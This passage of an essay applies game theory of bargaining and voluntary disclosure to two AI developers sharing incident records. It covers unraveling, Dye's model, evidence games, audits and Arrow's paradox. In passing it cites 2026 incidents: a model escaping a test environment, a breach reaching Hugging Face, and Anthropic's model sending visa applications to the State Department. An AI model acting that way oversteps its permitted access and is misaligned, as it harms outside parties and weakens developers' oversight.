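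The basic game treats A and B equally, but small changes can give one an advantage. De Clippel and colleagues show that patience is one source of bargaining power. In the version where acceptances take time to register, suppose A discounts the future at half B's rate. As both become very patient, A's weight in the bargaining solution rises from a half to two thirds. At that weight, B's payment falls to a fifth of its expected total. A developer that urgently needs a fix before launching a model would presumably be less patient and so get worse terms for the same record.

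Reliable communication has the same effect. If B's proposals are twice as likely to get lost as A's, and both probabilities are very small, A's weight is again two thirds.

In this game, A does worse if its proposal is more likely to take effect when both sides yield. Suppose that when both yield, A's proposal takes effect three quarters of the time and B's one quarter, with δ at 0.99. By yielding, A gives up its own terms only a quarter of the time, so it will accept an offer up to 4% below its demand to avoid the risk of insisting. B gives up its terms three quarters of the time, so it will accept only about 1.3% less than it demanded. B can therefore get a much larger concession from A than it would have to make itself. If both are risk neutral, A ends up with about a quarter of the total.

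In Okada's game, a party that is more likely to make the proposal does better, and its probability of proposing equals its weight in the Nash solution. The game differs in that a responder who refuses has to wait for another round in which the same party will probably propose again, so its prospects from refusing are poor. Whether control over the draft helps a developer therefore depends on the procedure, and the side whose lawyers write most of the final text does not necessarily have the stronger position.

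### Longer negotiations and conflicting beliefs

Two companies are unlikely to make one proposal each and then decide everything at once. De Clippel and colleagues also study a *war of attrition*, in which both sides make their proposals at the start and wait for the other to concede. An intermediary contacts them in turn and asks whether they will accept the other's terms. Each attempt to reach a company fails with probability ε, perhaps because the person responsible is unavailable, and each round of delay multiplies future payoffs by δ.

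The conditions for an equilibrium in which each side concedes when first asked are the same as in the two-stage game, except that

γ = δ(1 − ε) / (1 − εδ²).

If δ is 0.99 and one attempt in ten fails, γ is about 0.988. As δ approaches 1, so does γ, and any efficient limit is again a Myerson solution under the same conditions. However, de Clippel and colleagues have not extended the results on consistent beliefs to this game, so their proof doesn't rule out the wasteful ex post Nash contract in the version most like a real negotiation.

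The results also extend to parties with different priors. Two developers with the same attitude to risk waste nothing by splitting every total equally if they share a prior. But if both are risk averse and their priors differ, an equal split is always wasteful, because both could expect to gain from a small side bet on which state is true.

### Knowledge that nobody can check

All these limit results assume that the records become verifiable before the contract takes effect. If they don't, the incentive constraints return, and de Clippel and colleagues leave that case for later research. Okada suggests that the game would then need another stage after the agreement, in which both parties report their types to an arbitrator who carries out the contract. The analyst would have to study the negotiation and the reporting together, because what the parties learned while bargaining could change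 what they were willing to report.

There is some evidence that predictions become much weaker without verification. De Clippel and colleagues describe an unpublished 2017 paper by Kim on symmetric problems with two types and two possible outcomes. In that setting, every contract that is efficient given the incentive constraints can be an equilibrium outcome, and the standard ways of excluding unreasonable beliefs don't rule any of them out. Kim needs an additional requirement, which Myerson calls *coherence*, to single out his solution.

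For A and B, this problem mainly concerns the private costs of disclosure, which an examiner can't establish from the logs. If those costs determined how much B needed to be paid, the two developers couldn't use the limit results for verifiable types to predict the outcome of their negotiation.

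## Disclosure and silence before an agreement

In the bargaining models, A and B keep their records closed until they carry out the contract. Either developer could instead open its record before the talks in the hope of better terms. A developer with a reassuring record has a motive to do this, and economists have a well-known argument that the others must then open theirs too.

### How silence unravels

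Suppose an outsider, such as a customer or a possible partner, rates each developer on its safety. Each developer has a true *standing* between 0 (the worst possible record) and 1 (the best), with every value equally likely. The developer knows its standing and can either prove it by opening its files or stay silent, but it can't lie. The outsider rates a silent developer at the average standing of the developers that would stay silent.

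If nobody disclosed, the outsider would rate everyone at 0.5, so developers above 0.5 would do better by disclosing. Once they do, those who stay silent average 0.25, so developers between 0.25 and 0.5 disclose too. The average of the rest falls to 0.125, and more of them disclose. This process, which economists call *unraveling*, continues until everyone has disclosed except possibly a developer with a standing of 0, who gains nothing by it.

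Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved the result for a salesman who earns more when a customer buys more, and credited Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument. The salesman has several pieces of data about his product. His report must be true, but it can be vague. For instance, he may prove only that quality is at least 0.3.

The salesman could always reveal everything, so the report he chooses must sell at least as much as full disclosure would. The customer's estimate of quality is therefore never lower than the full data would justify. But a customer who reasons correctly is right on average, so can't overestimate in some cases without underestimating in others. Since the customer never underestimates, the estimate must be right in every case, and the salesman conceals nothing that matters to the purchase.

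In equilibrium the customer is extremely skeptical. If the salesman proves that quality is at least 0.3, the customer assumes it is exactly 0.3. Milgrom also considers a customer who can take in only some of the data. The salesman then shows the most favourable pieces, and the customer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst piece shown. If a developer had 30 incident reports and a rival had time to read ten, the rival should expect to see the ten most reassuring ones. It should then assume that the other twenty are no more reassuring than the worst of those ten.

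The result depends on the strong assumption that Milgrom's customer can check both the salesman's data and the statement "I have reported everything I know." Two AI developers would need an outside examiner for that.

### The cost of opening a record

Unraveling also stops early if disclosure is expensive. Robert Verrecchia added a fixed cost of disclosure to the model in 1983, and Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, sets out a simplified version. Let c be the cost, measured on the same scale as standing. A developer discloses only if its standing is at least T, where

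T − c = the average standing of developers below T.

If standings are spread evenly from 0 to 1, that average is T/2, so T = 2c. If the cost is 0.1, developers with standings below 0.2 stay silent and the outsider rates them at 0.1. If the cost is 0.5 or more, nobody discloses.

The threshold therefore rises with the cost of disclosure. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, notes that Verrecchia later found that more precise information lowers the threshold, because withholding it harms the firm more. An incident report with full logs should thus be harder to withhold than one with only a severity score, if both cost the same to disclose. In practice, the logs would probably cost more to disclose because they reveal more.

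Smith points out that a firm in this model would like to commit to never disclosing. Outsiders' ratings average 0.5 whatever the developers do, so disclosure only moves esteem from some developers to others. With a disclosure cost of 0.1, four fifths of developers disclose, and the average loss is 0.08. For incident reports, the model understates the overall benefit of disclosure because it leaves out what a rival can learn from a report. Smith similarly notes that disclosure may benefit others when its cost to the firm comes from helping competitors.

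### When an outsider can't tell whether evidence exists

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect their firm's future earnings. Verrecchia's kind of cost explains this poorly. In Dye's model, the manager sometimes has no information to release and cannot prove it. A manager with bad news can then stay silent and pass for one with no news.

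To apply this to a developer, let q be the probability that it has evidence about its standing, perhaps because it has searched its logs. A developer with evidence hides it if its standing is below some threshold T. The outsider who meets a silent developer must average over two groups. One has no evidence, makes up 1 − q of all developers, and has an average standing of 1/2. The other is hiding bad evidence, makes up qT of all developers, and has an average standing of T/2. A developer exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, so

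T = [(1 − q)/2 + qT²/2] / [(1 − q) + qT].

Multiplying out gives qT² + 2(1 − q)T − (1 − q) = 0. If s is the square root of 1 − q, the positive solution is

T = s/(1 + s).

| Chance of having evidence (q) | Hides evidence below | Share that disclose | Share that hide evidence | Share with no evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% | 21% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% | 9% | 1% |

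Even a small doubt about whether developers have evidence lets some of them withhold it. If 99% have evidence, about one in eleven of those keeps it back. The share of all developers that withhold evidence is s(1 − s), which is largest when q, the share with evidence, is 0.75. Better internal monitoring therefore makes concealment more common until three quarters of developers have evidence and less common after that, but it increases disclosure throughout.

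This hurts developers that have nothing to disclose. Their standing averages 0.5, but the outsider rates them at the threshold, which is 0.41 in the first row and only 0.09 in the last. The 0.09 rating is accurate on average, since 90% of the silent developers in that row are hiding something, but it is far too low for the other 10%.

Disclosure costs and doubt about whether a report exists together raise the threshold more than either does alone. A disclosure cost of 0.1 alone gives a threshold of 0.2, a q of 0.9 alone gives 0.24, and the two combined give 0.35. Both probably apply to incident reports, because disclosing them can help competitors and outsiders don't know which reports exist.

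### Why doubt about existence fits incidents

Developers found incidents similar to the Hugging Face breach only after it happened, so some of them may have been silent before it because they had noticed nothing to disclose. A developer can use a log to prove that an incident happened, but it has no comparable document to prove that it found none.

Smith considers Dye's model appropriate where outsiders can't tell whether managers have verifiable information, as with drug research, whose results arrive at unknown times. The model is less convincing for earnings forecasts, because a firm must know something about its own earnings. Similarly, hardly anyone would believe that a large AI developer had no incidents on file, but outsiders would be unsure whether it had particular kinds, such as a model escaping a test environment, and how many incidents there were. It therefore makes sense to give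 each kind its own q.

Doubt about the number of tests has much the same effect. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) study a sender that runs one public experiment and can then run more in private, publishing only the results it likes. Only the sender knows the maximum number of private experiments it can run. Their main application is to drug companies, which sometimes conceal unfavourable trials run after a drug's approval.

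In one of their examples, the receiver chooses an action worth 0, 2 or 3 to the sender. It chooses the action worth 3 if it thinks the chance of good news is above two thirds, 2 if the chance is between one third and two thirds, and 0 if it is lower. Suppose the public experiment leaves the chance at one half. The sender would get 2, but it could secretly run a decisive test and publish the result only if it was good. As long as the receiver suspected nothing, the sender would then get 3 if the result was good and still get 2 if it was bad. A receiver that expects this won't treat silence as neutral, and the sender can end up worse off than if it could promise not to run more tests.

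If the receiver knows the maximum number of tests, the problem disappears. The sender can run that many, including uninformative ones if necessary, and publish every result to prove that none is missing. A public register of planned safety evaluations might partly solve the same problem for AI developers, provided they could not run unregistered ones. It would not help with incidents in ordinary use, because those are unplanned.

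### Readers who don't assume the worst

Unraveling also requires people to draw the right conclusion from silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a simple laboratory game in which a sender could disclose private information to a receiver or say nothing. They also asked the players what they believed about each other. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Those who expected receivers to judge silence less harshly withheld more, and their expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not skeptical enough about undisclosed information.

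In a variant of the example, every developer has evidence, but a share n of outsiders naively rate a silent developer at 0.5, while the rest reason correctly. Developers then stay silent if they are below a threshold of n/(1 + n), which is 0.2 when a quarter of outsiders are naive. Dye's model gives the same 0.2 threshold when every outsider reasons correctly but about 6% of developers have no evidence.

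A rival developer with its own safety team should be harder to fool than a participant in a short experiment. But the experimental result about feedback is a reason for caution, because a developer may never find out what a competitor left out, while a receiver in a laboratory can learn the hidden number after each round.

### Full disclosure between rivals

Milgrom's salesman always wants the customer to think better of the product. Two rivals may not have such simple preferences, because each also acts on what it learns. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) traces how economists generalised the argument. Grossman and Milgrom assumed that every type strictly prefers to move the receiver's beliefs in one particular direction. Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura (1990), among others, studied broader conditions on preferences under which every equilibrium reveals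 everything.

Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet (2014) asked when full disclosure is possible among several players who share evidence and then choose their actions, a setting closer to that of A and B. Their condition requires each statement a party might make to have a *worst-case type*, meaning a type that could make the statement but that no other type able to make it would want to be mistaken for. If the others respond to a vague statement by assuming it came from that type, nobody gains from being vague. The condition makes full disclosure an equilibrium, but it doesn't rule out other equilibria.

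In the running example, B's two types can be ranked because a record about long-running agents adds more to the expected total. B would therefore like A to believe that B has such a record. A's types can't be ranked this way because both expect the same total at the interim stage, so B has no reason to treat A's silence as bad news.

Competition in the product market also affects disclosure. Smith's summary of that literature gives most weight to whether good news for a firm is also good news for its competitors. If a developer could prove that its own safeguards worked unusually well, competitors might scale back, so the developer would want to publish and silence would unravel. If the same evidence showed that agents in general were safer than people thought, competitors might expand, and the developer might prefer to keep quiet. In a model by Wagenhofer (1990), very good news would provoke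 another party into a harmful action, so a firm may disclose only moderate news.

#### When the other side has few choices

The customer in Milgrom's model can buy any quantity, so slightly better news always means slightly more sales. But a developer offered a sharing agreement may only be able to sign or refuse. Titova and Zhang (2025) explain in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* that a high-quality sender may not mind being pooled with lower-quality ones if the receiver accepts them all.

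*Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) has an example that fits the 0-to-1 scale. Suppose a rival will sign only if it expects a developer's standing to be at least 0.75. Every developer above 0.5 could prove that its standing is at least 0.5 and reveal nothing more. Their average is 0.75, so the rival would sign with all of them. A developer at 0.9 gains nothing by proving more, and one at 0.4 can't prove that much. Under full disclosure, the rival would sign with only the top quarter of developers, which is half as many.

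The pattern can be stranger when the rival has three choices, such as a full exchange, a limited one, or none. Suppose the rival offers a limited exchange when it estimates the developer's standing at 0.5 or above and a full one at 0.75 or above, and the developer values a limited exchange half as much as a full one. In the equilibrium that developers like best, those between 0.25 and about 0.31 make the same claim as those above about 0.69, and all of them get a full exchange. The developers in between get only a limited one. None of them could get a full exchange by revealing its true standing, because that standing is below 0.75.

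Full disclosure is also an equilibrium in these examples. Shishkin and colleagues find that the same setting can also support the outcome the sender likes best and every sender payoff between the two. So theory alone doesn't predict how much two developers would reveal before a yes-or-no decision.

#### Parties who lose by being fully known

Ali and colleagues study the opposite case, where a receiver that fully understands the other party can adjust its response finely enough to take everything that party would gain. Their leading example is a buyer facing a seller who makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the buyer proves exactly how much it values the good, the seller charges that amount.

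A developer that badly needs a rival's fix could lose by disclosing its own incident reports before a deal, because they would show how badly it needs the fix. Suppose developer A's value for rival B's record is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $1 million, and B names a final price. If A always stays silent, B charges $500,000 and sells half the time, so on average A gains $125,000 and B gets $250,000. If A reveals its exact value, B charges that amount, so B gets $500,000 on average and A gains nothing.

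A can do better by revealing a little about its value. Suppose it proves only which band its value falls in, where the top band is $500,000 to $1M, the next is $250,000 to $500,000, and each band is half as wide as the one above. B's best price is then the bottom of the band, and A always buys. A's average gain rises to about $167,000 and B's revenue to about $333,000. If A says anything vaguer, B can assume the highest value consistent with it and charge that, so A has no reason to depart from the bands.

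Ali and colleagues prove a much more general result. Under their assumptions, voluntary disclosure can produce, at least approximately, any pair of average payoffs that the sender could have produced by committing to a disclosure policy before learning its type. These include the payoffs from silence, from full disclosure, and from many policies in between. One assumption is that the sender never strictly gains from being fully known, which fits a developer facing a rival with all the bargaining power. It fits A and B in the running example less well, because each keeps a share of the gains even when both records are open.

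### How early disclosure destroys insurance

Even honest and complete disclosure can come too early. In 1971 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described how public information can make people worse off if it arrives before they have insured each other. Two farmers who don't know whose field will flood can agree to share the loss, but once a forecast shows which field will flood, the farmer whose field is safe has no reason to agree. Economists call this the *Hirshleifer effect*.

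It appears in the running example if either developer opens its record before the talks. Suppose A does so. If the record is general, the total is $12M, and B receives $4M under the Myerson solution. If the record is specialised, the total is $9M or $15M. B knows which, and receives $3M or $5M accordingly. B always receives a third of the actual total, so the terms are those of the ex post Nash contract. B has already borne the risk of what A's record would show, so it has no risk left to insure when they negotiate.

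The result is the same if B discloses its record instead. Suppose the record is about short tasks. B would still like a flat payment of $3.49M, since it doesn't know whether A's record will make the total $12M or $9M. A would agree if its own record were general, because it would otherwise expect to pay $4M. But if A's record were specialised, it would otherwise pay only $3M, so the flat payment would be a loss. A could accept that loss while B's record was private, because it would gain if B's record turned out to be about long-running agents. B's disclosure rules out that gain, so the Myerson solution now pays B $4M if A's record is general and $3M if it is specialised.

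| Type | Both records private | Either record public before the talks |
|---|---|---|
| B, short tasks | $3.5M | $4M or $3M, worth $3.482M |
| B, long-running agents | $4.5M | $4M or $5M, worth $4.486M |

A's average payoff is $8M in every case, so early disclosure costs B about $16,000 on average and benefits nobody. These figures come from applying the Myerson solution to one example and do not establish a general result.

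A contingent contract also weakens the motive for early disclosure. If B's record is about long-running agents, A pays B the contract's price for such a record, whatever A expected before the examiner read it. B would gain nothing by showing the record first and would lose its insurance. The motive is stronger if the two can agree only on a single fixed price. That price would be about $4M with both records closed, but a B with the more useful record could raise it to about $4.5M by opening its files. A would then take silence as a sign of a record about short tasks and offer about $3.5M. Unraveling would return and destroy any insurance between B's two types.

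So the theory gives developers a reason to sign before they disclose, provided the examiner can see the whole record. If B could withhold reports after signing, A would again have to guess what was missing. The insurance is also small, so if an incident exposed a fault that a rival needed to fix that week, the harm from waiting for a signature could easily exceed the insurance's value.

### The incident disclosures of 2026

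In the basic model of unraveling, the developers with the best records disclose first and those with the worst disclose last, with each disclosure making silence harder for the rest. The discovery of similar incidents at other firms after the Hugging Face breach resembles this only in part, because the first widely known case was a serious breach.

Dye's model fits the sequence better. After a public breach, outsiders expect other developers to search their own logs, so they think it more likely that a silent developer has evidence. If q rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the threshold falls from 0.41 to 0.24. Developers between those two figures start to disclose, while those below 0.24 stay silent. The model predicts that after a scandal, other companies will disclose moderately embarrassing incidents but keep the worst ones hidden. The 80 incidents that California alleges at OpenAI would be consistent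 with a lot of silence, but the number alone doesn't show how serious they were.

The same sequence could have other explanations. When a model reaches an outside system, the owner of that system may have evidence of the incident. Hugging Face could have published what it knew, and the State Department received the visa applications from Anthropic's model. A developer that expects the victim or a journalist to reveal an incident can only delay the news by staying silent, so its disclosure is weak evidence of what outsiders infer from silence.

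A shared contractor could also make disclosures cluster. If one firm ran tests for several developers, a mistake in its test environment could cause similar incidents at all of them. The developers would then disclose at about the same time because a single investigation had uncovered all the incidents.

Legal duty probably explains less, at least for public disclosure. California officials did not consider the Hugging Face breach reportable, and a notice to an authority, like the one OpenAI sent in Europe, need not become public. Even firms with a clear duty to disclose might not do so. *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose* (Dye, 2013) models firms that face penalties if caught and weigh the costs and benefits of complying.

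Companies may also disclose bad news to protect their reputation. Smith cites research by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma which found that voluntary disclosure models can't explain how often managers issue bad forecasts. In those models, managers care only about the current share price, but real managers may also want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits if they disclose late. Both motives seem likely for AI developers that need the trust of customers and governments.

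The timing of each disclosure would help separate these explanations. Unraveling requires a developer to have known about its incident and kept quiet until silence became worse for it than disclosure. A developer that found the incident only after searching its logs, and then published promptly, was not hiding anything. Anthropic's visa disclosure came in October for events in May and August, but the gap could reflect late discovery, a slow investigation or a decision to wait. Near-misses that never left a company's own systems would be a better test, since nobody outside could have reported them first.

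## Withholding and conditional disclosure under an agreement

De Clippel, Fanning and Rozen's theorems assume that both records become verifiable when A and B carry out their contract. Suppose instead that each developer decides what to show after signing, and that the other can check only the reports it sees.

### Refusing to show anything

B's simplest option is to show nothing. The contract can deter this by giving a silent developer neither money nor the other side's record. The survey *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2025) states that the contract needs a punishment for failing to produce promised evidence, and that every type capable of that failure must like the punishment less than its promised outcome. A and B can easily meet this requirement, because all the contracts considered so far pay B at least $3M in every state and would pay nothing if B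 stayed silent.

The clause works if everyone knows that B has a record. If B might have none, A can't tell whether B has nothing to disclose or is withholding something. This does little harm if A would have paid nothing for an empty record anyway. It matters a great deal if the contract rewards a developer for having had few incidents, because B could then earn the reward by withholding its record.

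Even when the record certainly exists, B may refuse if disclosure turns out to be expensive. Suppose that after the signing a victim of one of B's incidents files a lawsuit, and handing over the logs would now weaken B's defence. B will show its record only if the payment exceeds this new cost. The lowest payment that each type might receive therefore sets the largest cost it is certain to bear:

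| Type | Ex post Nash | Myerson | Harsanyi-Selten |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, short tasks | $3M | $3.5M | $4M |
| B, long-running agents | $4M | $4.5M | $4M |
| A, general record | $8M | $7.5M | $8M |
| A, specialised record | $6M | $5.5M | $5M |

If A doesn't know which record B has, it can count on B to disclose at a cost of up to $3M under the ex post Nash contract, $3.5M under Myerson's terms and $4M under the flat fee. But if B has a long record, it would accept a higher cost under Myerson's terms than under the flat fee. Also, when the total is only $9M, any extra money that keeps B willing to disclose comes out of A's share, so A becomes more likely to refuse if the unexpected cost falls on A.

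These thresholds apply only to surprises. If both sides had foreseen that disclosure would cost B an amount k, they would have bargained over a total of M − k. Under Myerson's terms B would then keep (E − k)/3 after its cost, where E is the total it expects, so A would pay it

E/3 + 2k/3.

If the cost is $5M and the record is short, the payment is $6.83M, so B keeps $1.83M after the cost and the exchange goes ahead. If the same $5M cost came as a surprise, B would refuse under all three contracts, even though the exchange would produce a net gain of $4M or $7M.

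The two could renegotiate to save that gain. If the examiner can verify the cost, this should be straightforward. If only B knows it, B has a reason to exaggerate, and the talks face the problem that Myerson and Satterthwaite described. Another remedy is to make a developer that withholds its record compensate the other for the resulting loss. Suppose A's record is specialised, B's is short and Myerson's terms apply. If B refused to disclose, it would lose $3.5M and also owe A $5.5M, so it would disclose at any cost below $9M, which is exactly when disclosure is worthwhile. But an examiner who has never seen B's record can only estimate A's loss. B could also end up worse off than if it had never signed, which the bargaining theory rules out.

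### Leaving out some of the reports

A developer that wants to hide something will more plausibly hand over most of its record than none of it. Hart, Kremer and Perry (2016), in *Evidence Games*, model an agent who holds several pieces of evidence and can show any subset of them, but can't fabricate any. A type with more evidence can then pass for a type with less. If L(t) is the set of types that type t can imitate in this way, including itself, and π(t) is what type t receives, the contract must satisfy

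π(t) ≥ π(s) for every s in L(t).

The incentive constraint requires only that no type gain by showing less. It would be much stricter if nobody could check the records, because any type could then claim to be any other.

Suppose that, in the running example, a long record contains everything in a short one plus some logs from long-running agents. B could hide those logs if it had them but couldn't invent them if it didn't. None of the three contracts gives B a reason to hide them. Myerson's terms pay $4.5M for the long record and $3.5M for the short one. Under the ex post Nash contract, B gets at least as much for the long record in both of the states that A's record allows. The flat fee is the same for either record, so B has no reason to show the extra logs either, and the slightest inconvenience could lead B to leave them out. If A's record were specialised, the total would fall from $15M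 to $9M.

Terms that pay less for a worse record, however, give a party a reason to withhold bad reports. Suppose B's record contains a fix for a common fault and, with probability one half, a later report showing that the fix failed. The exchange is worth $12M if the fix works and $6M if it doesn't, and A has no private information. With open records, B would get a third of the total, which is $4M if the fix works and $2M if it doesn't. But if B has the failure report, it can leave it out and collect $4M, so the constraint requires the payment with the report to be at least as high as the payment without it.

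A and B could agree on $3M in both cases, a third of the average total. If B has a working fix, it loses $1M compared with open records, because it can't prove that no failure report exists. B also needs a reason to hand over the failure report, such as being paid $3.05M with the report and $2.95M without it. A would then at least find out which fix not to install. A contract that deducted money for each embarrassing incident would instead give B a reason to hide the reports A could learn most from.

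When parties can withhold incident reports, terms that reward additional useful content still work, but terms that penalise a bad record work only if someone can find the missing reports.

### Whether committing in advance helps

Hart and colleagues prove that, in their setting, A can't extract bad news by fixing a schedule of payments before B decides what to show. Their example is a professor negotiating a salary with a dean who wants to pay what the professor is worth. Half of all professors have no evidence and are worth 60 on average. A quarter can prove they are worth 90, and a quarter hold evidence that they are worth only 30.

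If the dean sets the salary after seeing the evidence, the best professors show theirs and get 90. Those with bad evidence hide it among the professors who have none. The dean pays everyone in that group its average value,

(50% × 60 + 25% × 30) / 75% = 50.

Committing to a salary schedule doesn't improve on this. Professors would reveal bad evidence only if showing it paid more than showing nothing. That would move salaries further from what the professors are worth, since those with bad evidence are worth 30 and those with none are worth 60.

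Hart and colleagues' general theorem shows that all *truth-leaning* equilibria give the same payoffs as the best schedule the principal could have committed to. In these equilibria, an agent who would get the same reward either way shows everything, and there is a tiny chance that the whole truth comes out regardless. The theorem is limited to truth-leaning equilibria because there can be others. In one equilibrium of a variant of the salary example, nobody shows any evidence and the dean pays everyone 60. The best professors don't show their good evidence because the dean would treat it as a sign that they are also hiding something bad.

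Gieczewski and Titova (2026), in *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*, reach the same selection from the sender's side. They ask whether some group of types could announce a change of plan that only its members are able and willing to join. In the variant, all the professors who hold good evidence could announce that they will show it. The dean would then pay them 90, the group's average value, and they would all gain. Gieczewski and Titova prove that in Hart and colleagues' games every truth-leaning outcome passes this test.

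Rival developer A differs somewhat from a dean because it would rather pay less than the record is worth, and it wants the reports themselves as well as an accurate price. The theorem also depends on what each side cares about. Ben-Porath and colleagues illustrate this with an agent who has 1,000 possible types and always wants the highest possible estimate. Every type except type 1,000 can prove what it is. If the principal gains only from an exactly correct guess, without commitment it guesses 1,000 whenever it sees no evidence, because that type is slightly more likely than any other. Everyone therefore stays silent, and the principal is right with probability 2/1,001. If it committed to treating silence as type 0, it would be right with probability 999/1,001. Commitment adds nothing if the principal's loss grows more than proportionally with the size of the error, as with squared error.

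The no-commitment result also depends on the agent's preferences. In 2019 Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman extended it to a broader class of evidence games, in which the types' preferences over outcomes are either identical or exactly opposed. Hancart's *The (No) Value of Commitment* (2025) shows that the result can fail outside that class. In his example, the principal does better by committing to respond to one message with a lottery between its most extreme actions, even though it would not want to run that lottery once the message arrived.

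B's preferences belong to the simple class if it only wants a larger payment. If B loses much more by disclosing some records than others, its types no longer rank the outcomes the same way, and a promise made in advance may help reveal the truth. Signing early also insures the parties against each other's records, a benefit the single-agent theorems do not cover.

### When a developer can hide only a little

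*Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986) asks when the revelation principle still holds if a party's true type limits what it can claim. When the principle holds, economists can consider only mechanisms in which parties report their types honestly. Hart and colleagues describe the answer as a transitivity condition. If type t can pass for s, and s can pass for r, then t must be able to pass for r. Developers that can freely omit incident reports meet this condition, because a developer that can drop one report and then another can drop both.

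The condition could fail if a small gap in the record would go unnoticed but a large one would be detected. Suppose B has one, two or three serious incidents and can hide one undetected, but not two. A and B want B to receive $4M if it has one or two incidents and $2M if it has three. A contract that bases these payments on the number of incidents B shows won't work, because if B had three, it would show two and collect $4M.

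A contract that pays $4M only for showing exactly one incident produces the intended payments. If developer B has two incidents, it hides one and receives $4M. If B has three, it must still show at least two, so it receives $2M. But the payments come out right only because the contract encourages B to conceal an incident when it has two, and A never reads that report. A contract with the right payments can therefore still be a bad one if safety depends on what the reports contain.

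### What audits add

An audit relaxes the constraint by making omission risky. Return to the fix that may have failed, with B due $4M without a failure report and $2M with one. Let a be the probability that an examiner finds a hidden report, in which case B gets nothing. B is honest if

√2 ≥ (1 − a) × √4,

which requires a to be at least 29%. If B were risk neutral, the examiner would have to find hidden reports half the time. An examiner whose searches always succeed would need to search only 29% of exchanges, and one who finds a hidden report in half of all searches would need to search about 59% of them. With enough auditing, A and B can go back to paying less for a fix that failed, and a B whose fix works no longer subsidises one whose fix doesn't.

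A's threat to audit B has to be credible. If the threat keeps B's reports truthful, the audits will find nothing, and A will be tempted to stop paying for them. The contract should therefore fix the frequency of audits in advance and specify what happens when one contradicts B's report. *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (2019), a study of decisions that rest on claims someone can pay to check, includes such provisions in its mechanisms.

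An examiner with little time can still learn a lot by choosing what to read at random, an idea Ben-Porath and colleagues credit to Glazer and Rubinstein (2004). Suppose the contract pays $4.5M for two particular logs and $3.5M for either one alone, but the examiner can read only one. If B claims to have both, the examiner picks one at random, and B gets nothing if it can't produce that log. If B had only one log, claiming both would give it an even chance of $4.5M or nothing. B values that gamble at about $1.1M, so it would rather admit to having one log and take the $3.5M. This method confirms that B has everything it claims, but finding out whether B is hiding anything else requires a search of B's own systems.

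The freedom to hide failures can also change what a developer does before there is anything to report. In an example from Ben-Porath and colleagues, a manager chooses between a project worth 4 for certain and one worth 6 or 0 with equal probability. The manager cares only about the firm's current share price and may be able to prove the result. If investors expected the safe project, they would value the firm at 4 when the manager said nothing. The manager could then switch to the gamble, announce the result if it was 6 and say nothing if it was 0, so investors can't expect the safe project in equilibrium. In the general model, the firm can lose up to half of its best possible expected value. A developer paid for successful safeguards might likewise prefer to try a risky one if it expects it can withhold reports of failure. Audits would reduce this temptation too.

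### Who shows first

So far, the parties have settled the price before anyone reads a record. Without an agreement, B would have to convince A that its record is worth buying, and the best proof is the record itself. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). A buyer can't judge what information is worth until it has the information, and by then it no longer needs to pay. Economists call this *Arrow's paradox*.

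Verifiability doesn't help by itself, because once A has checked the logs of an incident, it already has the diagnosis. A laptop maker, by contrast, can test a sample chip and still have to buy the rest. B could show only a summary, but that would prove less and might still reveal a lot. As with the news of the Hugging Face breach, a rival can learn where to look from even one sentence about what kind of safeguard failed.

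A contingent contract with an examiner avoids the paradox because the examiner reads the record and establishes which price applies before A sees it. A receives the record only after it is committed to paying, so it has to trust the examiner's classification.

Rivals sometimes share information without a contract. In *Conversations among Competitors* (2008), Jeremy Stein modelled two competitors who take turns sharing ideas. Each shares a good idea because the other may build on it and return something better, and neither can produce the next idea alone.

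A simplified version shows the trade-off. Suppose each new finding is worth $1M to a developer that holds it and costs that developer θ million when its rival holds it too. A has a finding. If A passes it on, B makes a further finding with probability p and passes that back, A may then make another, and so on until somebody has nothing new. If V is the value to A of passing on its latest finding, in millions of dollars, then

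V = −θ + p(1 − θ) + p²(1 + V).

The first term is A's loss when B learns the finding. The next is A's net gain if B makes a new one and shares it. The last is the chance that this leads A to yet another finding, worth $1M in itself, which A can pass on in turn. Solving gives

V = (p − θ) / (1 − p).

A shares if p is greater than θ. With θ at 0.4 and p at 0.6, passing on the finding is worth $0.5M to A. If p is only 0.3, A would lose about $0.14M by sharing, so it stays silent. Rivals in fierce competition therefore keep talking only if the conversation is very productive. Stein also finds that when ideas pass along a chain of people, the more valuable ones tend to stay within small groups, while underdeveloped ones can travel far. By analogy, vague warnings about a type of failure might circulate widely among developers, while detailed fixes stay among a few of them.

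The model fits joint investigation better than the exchange of old files. If A's report helps B find the same fault in its own logs, B's next report depends on A's last one. But if B's reports are already complete, B doesn't need A's reports to produce them, and A has less reason to keep B informed.

The exchange must also have no known end. If both developers know that the tenth report is the last, whoever holds it gains nothing by sharing it. The holder of the ninth therefore expects no reply and keeps that one too, and by the same reasoning nobody shares the first. Splitting a record into small batches limits what a developer can lose by sharing alone. In the sharing dilemma described earlier, that loss is $5M. With ten equal batches exchanged in turn, the developer would lose only $0.5M before discovering that its rival wasn't going to reciprocate, but a rival that knew which batch was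 the last would still want to keep it.

### Devices that disclose only to each other

Neither side has to disclose first if each can make its disclosure depend on the other's. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) study an idealised technology that allows this. They have in mind AI systems that bargain on behalf of people and can inspect each other's workings.

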